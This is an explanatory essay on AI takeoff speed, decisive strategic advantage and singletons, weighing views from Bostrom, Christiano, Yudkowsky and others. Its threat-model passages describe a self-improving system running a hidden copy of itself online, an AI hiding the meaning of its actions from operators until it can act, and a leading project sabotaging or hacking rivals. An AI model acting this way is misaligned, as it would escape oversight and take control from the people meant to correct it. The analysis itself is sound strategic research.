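# If AI is widely deployed before it can improve itself: early access, many powers and decisive strategic advantage

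## What the question is, and the words it needs

Researchers who expect AI to surpass humans in nearly every field disagree about what the world will look like when it does. Some think weaker AI will already have transformed the economy and the balance of power between states. Others think AI will have barely changed the world before then. The answer affects who could use AI that capable to dominate everyone else, and who could stop them.

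In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend), compared the two pictures. He imagined people carrying out their AI strategies "in a world where everything is already going crazy". He understood his opponents to be imagining the same strategies in a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain the means to dominate it. If governments planned to inspect the leading laboratories, for example, inspectors in the first world would have several years of alarming news to learn from and AI of their own to help them, whereas those in the second might first hear of the decisive system when it acted.

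Christiano leaned toward the first picture, mainly because someone can usually build a worse version of a technology earlier and get nearly as much use out of it. He still gave the second picture about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In Christiano's version of the second picture, economic growth leaps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of sudden change, rejected that description. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI kills everyone.

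### Takeoff, and what could drive it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of the process, expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year, and that last stretch is the takeoff in the strict sense.

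AI could advance so far so quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, with little need for humans. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketched, a system inside a laboratory such as DeepMind first helps with a dozen experiments on smaller AIs. Its successor works on its own design and produces a version substantially better at redesigning AIs. The excited developers give that version ten times the computing time, and a few rounds later the system is running a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky offered this as a possibility nobody had ruled out and warned readers not to treat it as his whole case.

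The words "with little need for humans" matter because almost every useful tool helps a little in making its next version. Katja Grace gives Google as an example in *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose Google makes its search 10 percent faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its work time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a speedup to count as an explosion. If Google's products did nearly everything its staff needed, the same 10 percent gain would speed up the next round by close to 10 percent. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

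His model of the process is a single ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). In a very simple version, outsiders contribute a constant effort c, the system adds effort equal to its own ability I, and the difficulty R stays fixed:

dI/dt = (c + I) / R

While I is much smaller than c, ability grows almost linearly. At I = c, the crossover, the system does half the work. Far beyond that point, ability doubles every 0.69R units of time, so growth depends heavily on R. If the remaining problems get harder in proportion to the system's ability, growth becomes nearly linear again and self-improvement produces no explosion. Bostrom thought the difficulty would probably hold steady or fall around human level. Grace, who set out his argument step by step, did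 not think the argument held.

### Two ways to measure its speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Davidson's final year would be a moderate takeoff.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the longer essay behind his short post, measures takeoff by world output, a choice that later critics disputed. On this measure, a takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. Output that grows at a steady rate g doubles in n years when (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. That gives about 19 percent a year for a four-year doubling and 100 percent for a one-year doubling. At 3 percent, roughly the starting point in Christiano's account, a doubling takes 23 years. Even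 the "slow" scenario therefore includes four years of growth at about six times that rate before the first one-year doubling begins.

A slow takeoff can also be over quickly. Suppose output grows by 8 percent in one year, then by 14, 22 and 35 percent in the next three, so that it doubles in four years. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow, though annual growth has gone from the rate of a strong boom to an unprecedented 100 percent. Even more abrupt cases count as slow. Three ordinary years of 3 percent growth and a fourth of 83 percent also double output, and a one-year doubling could follow immediately. People would then have about a year of visible warning.

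The test compares two intervals, one four times as long as the other, so it works on any timescale. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has written extensively on takeoff, searched estimates of gross world product for past episodes that would count as fast. One near miss came after 1300, when output doubled within 300 years although it had not doubled in the preceding 1,200. The episode technically doesn't count, because output had doubled over an earlier 1,200-year stretch. Output had also shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth looks partly like recovery.

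"Slow" is a poor name for a change that might take five years and that Bostrom would call moderate. "Gradual takeoff" is a better name when slightly weaker AI has already transformed the world, and "sudden takeoff" when the decisive system arrives before weaker AI has changed the world much. In a gradual takeoff, AI has large effects sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's use of "sooner" for this, because the date of that arrival is itself in dispute. Measured from today, the large effects may come later in a gradual takeoff.

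### An advantage, and what its holder does with it

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a set of technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. The standard example is the American monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. If that monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage, the United States had one for four years and did not use it to dominate the world.

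The American nuclear monopoly may not have been a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader argued that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with the few weapons it had in the first year, built more while its rival was in disarray, and ended up dominant. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. This reader added that the Soviets had good air defenses, that the Americans had no missiles, and that losing a few cities might have sent the Red Army across the rest of Europe. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, another online discussion, thinks the Americans probably had the advantage but "didn't push" it, and asks for help from someone who knows the history better. The reply about 1941 seems strong for the first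 year, when bombs were scarce, but weaker for the later years of the monopoly.

Either way, having an advantage is different from using it. A state may hold back out of conscience or because it is unwilling to take the risk. Most people would not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but Bostrom doubts that this sort of caution would restrain an artificial system, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on how AI might change relations between states, makes the related claim that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive advantage one after another without any of them using it to lock in its position. That is plausible, and a single case of restraint in the 1940s does not refute it.

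An advantage also depends on what others have. Christiano thought that even a crude forerunner of general AI, one that compared to the later system as a chimpanzee does to a human, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. The same forerunner would give its owner much less of an advantage in a world full of systems nearly as good. What weaker AI does first therefore affects who can dominate whom.

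A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), its powers include preventing any threat to its own supremacy and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that no one could thwart would all be singletons. A singleton may stay mostly out of sight, enforcing a few background rules and leaving almost everything else to its inhabitants.

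A singleton and a decisive strategic advantage can each exist without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. An actor with a decisive advantage may choose not to build a singleton, and a singleton may form without anyone holding such an advantage, for instance if states agree to pool their authority after a terrible war. Bostrom thought a decisive lead in AI was one likely route to a singleton, since the leader could use its technology to stop others from catching up. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how this could happen. One side automates AI research first, and its small lead widens as each generation of systems builds the next. It then uses that lead to interfere with rival projects while it builds up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage.

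In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several actors keep comparable power through the takeoff. The Industrial Revolution is the usual model. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that industry concentrated enormous power in a few leading countries. But there were always at least a few, and they kept one another in check. Countries without industry fared much worse, so a multipolar outcome is not necessarily good for everyone.

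### Speed, early impact and the spread of power

Arguments about takeoff often fail to distinguish three questions: how fast AI capability grows, how early AI matters to the rest of the world, and how widely power is spread once the fastest growth is over. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), separates the speed of takeoff from the concentration of power, unlike much of the older debate.

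The first two questions can easily have different answers. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. While the AI part is tiny, it can grow quickly for years without noticeably affecting the total. If AI accounts for 0.1 percent of output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows at 3 percent, total output grows by about 3 percent in the first year, then by 4, 7, 19, 58 and 142 percent. The technology improves at the same pace throughout, with no jump. Yet the first one-year doubling begins shortly before any four-year doubling is complete, so this takeoff narrowly fails Christiano's test and counts as fast. If the AI part triples each year instead, the takeoff passes.

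How widely power is spread is a separate question from how fast AI improves. Suppose two laboratories are on the same path, and the leader's systems double in ability every six months, a 64-fold gain over a three-year takeoff. If the follower is three months behind, its systems always have about 71 percent of the leader's ability, and the two may well hold each other in check. If it is two years behind, its systems have only one sixteenth of the leader's ability, though capability grows at the same speed in both cases. A much faster takeoff doesn't settle how power is spread either. If ability doubles every week, a follower three days behind still has about three quarters of the leader's ability.

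The outcome in this example depends on how the clock-time lead, meaning the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, compares with the doubling time. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one power or several will emerge, starts from much the same comparison but calls it too vague to settle the question, because nobody has said how many other factors matter or how they combine. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* names some of these factors. Like a fast takeoff, a monopoly over AI development and strong incentives to capture power make a singleton more likely, while decentralized development makes it less likely. The two-laboratory calculation leaves these factors out. It also assumes that the follower keeps making progress, which the leader might prevent through sabotage.

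There are four broad views on these questions. The first is that one project pulls ahead of an unprepared world. The second is that AI changes the world before it can improve itself, and power stays spread among many actors. The third is that takeoff is gradual but a lead can still become decisive, through technology or through economic growth alone. The fourth is that humans can lose control even if no single actor wins. Supporters of these views disagree about whether AI will transform the world before it can improve itself, how long leads last, where the first highly capable systems will be and who will use them first, and whether a leader could overcome rivals who have nuclear weapons.

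## The view that one project pulls ahead of an unprepared world

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. The answer depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. If the takeoff lasts a few days and the second project is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the takeoff lasted months or years.

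Yudkowsky denies that weaker AI must transform the world before one project pulls ahead, so that project's rivals, and any government that might have stopped it, could have very little warning.

### How far apart rivals usually are

To get a sense of typical gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both regarded as strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap (months) | Third |
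|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 | United Kingdom, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 | United Kingdom, 1968 (bought from the United States) |
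| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 | United Kingdom, 1979 |

Every gap is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. If each race had ended in a takeoff lasting a year, three of the six leaders would have completed theirs before their nearest rival's began. The third country usually followed years after the second.

These figures are rough. The 36 months for the fusion bomb are counted to 1955, the year of the first Soviet test in which fusion supplied most of the power. Counting to the cruder Soviet test of 1953, the gap is less than a year. Missiles are also a doubtful guide to software, and Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be closer to AI. Academics discovered two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s,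 a secret lead of several years that required no factories. Measured leads between today's AI laboratories would be better evidence than these cases.

Gaps between the leader in a technology and its followers have shrunk over the centuries (China once kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years), but Bostrom doubted they would disappear. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely. A reader in the 2014 discussion that Katja Grace led objected that a government with such good surveillance could copy the leader's code and run it. Another reader answered that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might suit different hardware. Bostrom himself noted that a thief could carry an early self-improving AI out on a memory stick.

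### Why a lead might grow during the takeoff

A follower can normally narrow the gap by copying the leader. Bostrom compared the follower to a cyclist who rides in the shelter of those in front but loses it by dropping too far back. A project that falls too far behind may likewise no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries. The leader might also stop its leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the leader is itself an AI, it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

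Acceleration matters more than any of this. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months ahead. When the leader finishes, the follower is halfway through its own takeoff and still three months short of the crossover. The two takeoffs overlapped, but the leader now has a superintelligence and six months in which to disable the follower before it has one too.

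Bostrom's simple growth equation, dI/dt = (c + I)/R, gives an idea of the size of the effect. He considers a case in which the work gets easier as the system improves, so that R = 1/I. Before the crossover, outsiders do practically all the work and ability doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, the system adds its own effort:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18. If a second project follows the same path six months later, the leader is about 26 percent more capable than the follower at the leader's crossover and 2.3 times as capable a year after that. When the leader completes the thousandfold gain, it is about 260 times as capable, though it is still only six months ahead in time.

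Nearly all of the divergence comes in the last few months, when the equation is least believable. The curve reaches infinity at month 18, which nobody takes literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examined what such curves depend on and singled out the generation time, the time one full round of improvement takes. If the first round takes two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and growth can shoot up without limit in that time. If some step, such as training a new model, always takes a minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any period. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes vertical.

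A minimum generation time weakens Bostrom's case but doesn't refute it. If each generation takes at least three months, a follower six months behind is at most two generations behind. The leader is then at most four times as capable if each generation doubles ability, or a hundred times as capable if each multiplies it by ten. Ord still expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

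Grace also pointed out that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader must therefore pull away mainly after the crossover, and only if the feedback is strong enough. On the strength of that feedback, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited. It reports mixed evidence on whether scarce computing power would prevent one. Productivity gains from automated research have not reached the necessary threshold, but newer systems are probably approaching it.

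The leader must also keep control of its own project. Bostrom expected governments to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, and to steal or destroy foreign ones. So the view holds only if governments act late or are the leader themselves. He thought they might well fail to recognize an approaching takeoff in time. A secret project could pass for ordinary software development, and politicians might ignore their own intelligence agencies. Several physicists had to persuade one another, and finally Einstein, to get a letter about the atomic bomb to President Roosevelt, who remained skeptical even when the project was at full scale. This part of the case is much weaker if the leading projects are large and famous, since a government can watch a few well-funded laboratories far more easily than it can find a hidden one.

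### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world domination

While the American nuclear monopoly lasted, people proposed two ways of using it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, among others, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. Whether or not this could have worked, Bostrom thought that conquest by nuclear war would have meant an almost unthinkable loss of lives, money and moral standing.

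The gentler proposal was the Baruch plan of 1946. The United States would give up its nuclear monopoly to an international agency controlling uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote him. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the Soviets would also have had to accept intrusive inspections and forgo a bomb of their own, in return for an American promise to disarm eventually. The Soviets demanded a rewrite, and the talks dragged on until they tested a bomb in 1949.

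The Americans also didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts how scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. A government that overestimates how long its monopoly will last may still be bargaining when it ends.

Bostrom doubted that a superintelligent AI with a similar lead would show the same restraint. Extra territory is worth less to a state than what it already has, but an AI might value each additional unit of resources as much as the first. People also refuse some actions whatever the payoff, and they hesitate before irreversible steps because revolutions often fail to achieve what the revolutionaries wanted. An AI might lack such scruples and be better able to predict the outcome.

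Human conspirators also have to worry about being excluded by one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to leave the existing rules alone. An AI that is a single unified agent doesn't face this problem.

A large enough technological lead would also make a monopoly easier to secure. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm voluntarily. Shulman (2011) had made a similar point using the gaps between the first five nuclear powers' first tests, which took place from 1945 to 1964. If an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, gaps of that length would let the leader secure its monopoly far more easily than the United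 States could have.

The argument about cost seems stronger because it also applies to human leaders, though a rival with nuclear weapons would raise the cost again. The argument about motives applies only if the AI itself decides. If a company or government controls the AI, ordinary caution and mutual suspicion matter again. Bostrom also showed only that an AI could lack human restraint, and whether a particular AI would lack it depends on how its developers built it.

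### Yudkowsky's case against a transformed world

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky commented passage by passage on Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky expected output to grow 5 percent a year until the end. At that rate output takes 14 years to double, so no four-year doubling would come first.

Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly as large an effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't airplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's technology but far less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world.

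Some effects also appear only once a capability passes a threshold. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can conceal 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has good reason to do nothing, since they would catch it, while one that can conceal everything has good reason to act. The two systems might be only hours apart in development, and the earlier one would have no visible effect.

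Bureaucracy also slows the deployment of AI. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time overall, because approval and manufacture take far longer than design. Self-driving cars need permission to use the roads. Yudkowsky expected such barriers to keep weaker AI from having much effect on economic output statistics until a system arrived that could get around them. Self-improvement would shorten the wait for that system, since a laboratory could use its best systems to build better ones before selling anything.

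Yudkowsky and Christiano come closest to the root of their disagreement when they discuss the comparison with chimpanzees. Christiano replied that chimpanzees did not evolve to be useful, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that evolution got from an ape to a nuclear engineer by adding relatively few genes. The same brain that evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other humans could also handle metallurgy and reactor physics. He concluded that there must be some way to gain many abilities at once, and that AI developers may find it before their shallower systems have spread through the economy.

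Yudkowsky's examples show that having 95 percent of the technology need not mean having 95 percent of the effect, but they don't show how often the effect lags so far behind. His forecast is also about output, which can stay on trend while governments become thoroughly alarmed. Yudkowsky's answer was that the world was in some sense alarmed about Covid, and regulators still carried on at a leisurely pace.

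### Could one project outproduce the world?

In a guest note for Grace's discussion, Christiano made a different argument against the view. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a better method still does less than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

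World output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, an eighth of that, so the estimate is if anything generous to the small team. To match the whole world, the team would need a factor of 80,000. But a project with a larger budget needs a smaller factor, and one that spends $100 billion a year reaches $10 trillion with a factor of 100.

One commenter, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement was too strong, because a project needn't outproduce the world if it can dominate a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He was right, since the militaries spent somewhat under $2 trillion a year. He also thought that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and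 that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal from the world. He said an AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred men each. Epidemics and large numbers of local allies helped them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans. His reply is a fair objection to counting only the resources a project starts with, though it makes the outcome depend on whether others are willing to help.

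Christiano took more seriously a route to dominance in which the value of different resources changes abruptly. If AI research went from a small part of the world economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent without becoming more productive. But the company would already have to own at least 90 percent of the newly valuable resource. If three companies each held a third of it, the same change would produce three great powers. The change would also have to surprise people, because investors and governments that saw it coming would buy or seize a stake in advance. Christiano thought this scenario unlikely but worth thinking about.

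### Experiments take time

Even a superintelligence would have to learn how the world works before it could build decisive new technology. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up that learning.

In Luuk's model, an agent chooses which hypothesis to test next. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best one available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r, the share of hypotheses that are worth testing. Its chance of a useful test is therefore

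π = β + (1 − β)r

and the advantage of a smarter agent over a duller one is the ratio of their two values of π. Take β = 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer the advantage rises, but it can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine.

Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 real hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others. The harder settings also included 900 useless ones. Each test took 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

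Luuk calls the result a dilemma for believers in fast takeoff. When good hypotheses are plentiful, the superintelligence is only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary agent, because there is little for intelligence to improve. With three useless hypotheses for every real one, it is 7.5 times as fast, but mainly because the ordinary agent wastes time on the useless ones. The superintelligence itself takes 13 steps, compared with 12 when good hypotheses are plentiful. It can therefore have a large advantage over others and still progress slowly. Luuk expects any explosion of competence that needs physical discoveries to take months or years.

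Mandatory approvals slow a superintelligence further. In the digital setting, they cut its advantage over the ordinary agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. This complicates Yudkowsky's argument, which relies on bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from changing the world. The same bureaucracy would also delay the decisive system unless it could evade the rules.

The numbers depend heavily on Luuk's assumptions. Physical work comes out about 95 times slower because he assumes each physical test takes 100 times as long. The ceiling of nine comes from his chosen values of β, which aren't measurements of any real laboratory. Most importantly, intelligence in the model improves only the choice of hypothesis, and never makes a test quicker or more informative. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,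 disputes this. It argues that an AI might engineer bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that it need not wait for human lab workers, or skip the tests by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. It also argues that minds running at 10,000 times human speed would notice that experiments were the bottleneck and work on that.

Supporters of the view have another reply, which doesn't depend on bacteria. Luuk accepts that digital trial and error can be fast and that existing knowledge may already be enough for a catastrophe. Much of AI research is digital, so a leader could complete most of its takeoff in software, break into its rivals' computers, and only then begin the slow physical work. If everyone's experiments take equally long, a follower who starts six months later also finishes six months later, and the leader has those six months alone with whatever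 it has built.

That reply fails if a system cannot become generally superintelligent in software alone. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most things. In many cases the data don't exist, so learning more from less data wouldn't help. AI would have to practice in the world, which would be slow and expensive, and the world would change in the meantime. Yudkowsky's nuclear engineer is the natural counterexample, since no human ancestor practiced reactor physics. But human engineers had centuries of other people's experiments to learn from, and they still had to build a test pile before a power plant.

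## The view that AI changes the world first and power stays spread

Christiano expects weaker AI to change the world first because a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of general AI would have almost as big an impact. Many readers have also concluded from this that nobody could use the strongest AI, when it arrives, to dominate everyone else. They may well be right, but that conclusion requires several more steps, and Christiano argued for only some of them.

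### A slightly worse AI comes first and matters nearly as much

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Christiano gave an economic reason for it in a passage that he and Yudkowsky discuss. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of "absurd profits". Christiano also expects people to see general AI coming and invest heavily, so he doubts that this opportunity would be missed.

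The second premise matters more, and Christiano means it to cover military strength as well as economic growth. He uses the same reasoning against several arguments for a sudden takeoff. He argues that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI may be fast, but some AI in between will take an intermediate time. He also argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average and runs away if it causes 1.001. But in Bostrom's equation, human researchers contribute both before and after the crossover, so growth rises smoothly through it.

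Christiano thought his argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Fission releases millions of times as much energy per kilogram as a chemical explosive, so physicists could explain before 1945 why the first bomb would be a leap. Christiano wrote that an argument for sudden AI takeoff anywhere near as strong as this one would pretty much persuade him, but that he had not found any. But nuclear weapons are also the technology that came closest to giving one country a decisive strategic advantage, so a track record covering all technologies may be a poor guide to the few that decide wars.

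### The chimpanzee comparison

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build reactors. If the slightly worse AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the takeoff would probably be sudden.

Christiano answers that chimpanzees did not evolve to be useful. Being able to do science or design technology would make little difference to a chimpanzee's daily life, and natural selection does not favor skills that will only help distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if groups that pass on knowledge can easily outcompete groups that don't. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science could therefore have failed to evolve for a very long time. Christiano expects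 AI developers to make such changes early.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's answer plausible but far from fully convincing. The answer depends on two claims. The essay gives about a 50 percent chance to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only 30 percent to the second, that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the claims are independent, the chance that both are true is about 15 percent, though progress could still be gradual for some other reason.

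Alternatively, culture may not be very useful to a species until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, 1/(1 − p) individuals in a row will have the skill before someone miscopies it. That is 10 individuals if p is 90 percent, 20 if 95 percent and 100 if 99 percent. Steady improvement in copying would then have made culture abruptly more valuable, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

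The same arithmetic applies to AI. A system that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90 percent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, finishes the task 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. A slightly worse AI can therefore be much less useful, although here too there are intermediate stages.

Human researchers also overlook simple ideas. The field of AI dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on their limitations. If researchers discover a neglected idea late, when they have far more computing power, the jump could be larger than if they had found it earlier. Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. If they train on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over to others, their situation is much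 like evolution's.

The best reason to side with Christiano, given in one of the essay's footnotes, is that people can supply the abilities an AI lacks. A system that does most of a job can earn money while a human does the rest, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive.

A reader of Christiano's post raised the harder case of John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an ordinary person's but who was far better at producing new technology. Christiano agreed that his answer was weaker here, because evolution comes closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He compared the gap to one in half-marathon times, between an average runner and one about 50 percent faster. The land speed record took around eight years to rise by that much. If information technology improves ten times as fast, AI would go from an ordinary person's level to von Neumann's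 in less than ten months. Christiano joked that the analogy seemed worse now that it undermined his point. If the estimate is roughly right, a rival ten months behind would have AI at the level of ordinary researchers when the leader's AI had reached von Neumann's.

### Why power might stay spread

Even if both premises are true, the slightly worse AI could be the leading company's own previous model, and power stays spread only if someone else has one too. Christiano wrote in his longer 2018 essay that "someone else" could train a slightly worse AI first, and the potential profits explain why they would try. He gave more detail in 2019 when he responded to Kokotajlo's argument that a leading project could hoard its discoveries until its lead became decisive.

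Christiano's response was mainly about trade. An AI project has to buy chips, energy, data and other people's software. It can buy more of these and improve faster if it sells the use of its technology; otherwise it depends on investors. If the world economy doubles every year, a project with a fixed budget will have an eighth of its original share of world spending after three years, while a project that sells can grow with the economy or faster.

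Christiano doubted that a hoarder could make up the difference through brilliant ideas, because he thought AI progress comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and less from a few clever people talking to one another. He accepted that if such people still drove progress once AI dominated the economy, a sufficiently well-coordinated cartel of them could gain a decisive advantage.

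However, trade can spread the use of a technology without spreading the ability to make it. Wei Dai, who took part in the same exchange, pointed out that Google sells access to its search technology without revealing how it works. A company could rent out its AI in the same way and forbid customers to use it for AI research, earning revenue while keeping its methods secret. Christiano gave good reasons to expect the leader to sell, but the buyers might still be unable to build a rival system.

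Christiano's second premise fairly directly implies that runners-up could resist the leader, provided that slightly worse AI means slightly worse armies. Readers who cite him have added that coalitions would form to balance the leader. If the leader is one and a half times as strong as each of five rivals, the five together have more than three times its strength, but if it is ten times as strong as each, they have only half. This assumes that the rivals can cooperate and that their strengths can be added together, which is doubtful when one side has weapons of a different generation.

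Christiano defended the coalition argument, which he had not introduced, when Kokotajlo doubted that such a coalition could form. He saw no reason why it would be hard to form or why a few people would control it. By default, he expected it to look much like the world economy, with workers getting a smaller share of income. That would be an odd coalition, since the leader trades in the world economy too. To balance the leader, the other members would have to stop selling it chips, or at least threaten to.

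Christiano conceded that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war with ease, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He objected to the idea that a mere company could do it. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and he thought an actor of that size was better described as a coalition of states. A smaller project could win if economies of scale mattered enough, but only if investors had badly misjudged its value. If governments take over the leading projects, as Bostrom expected, Christiano's concession applies to the actors most likely to lead.

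### Hanson's argument from shared innovation

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it at length online in 2008 and again in a live debate in 2011. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but their arguments are quite different.

Hanson doubts what he calls a "local" intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of the scenario, in which a small team with a single AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in AI software architecture and rapidly pulls ahead. In a response to Bostrom, Hanson asked how such a project could become better at innovation than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can.

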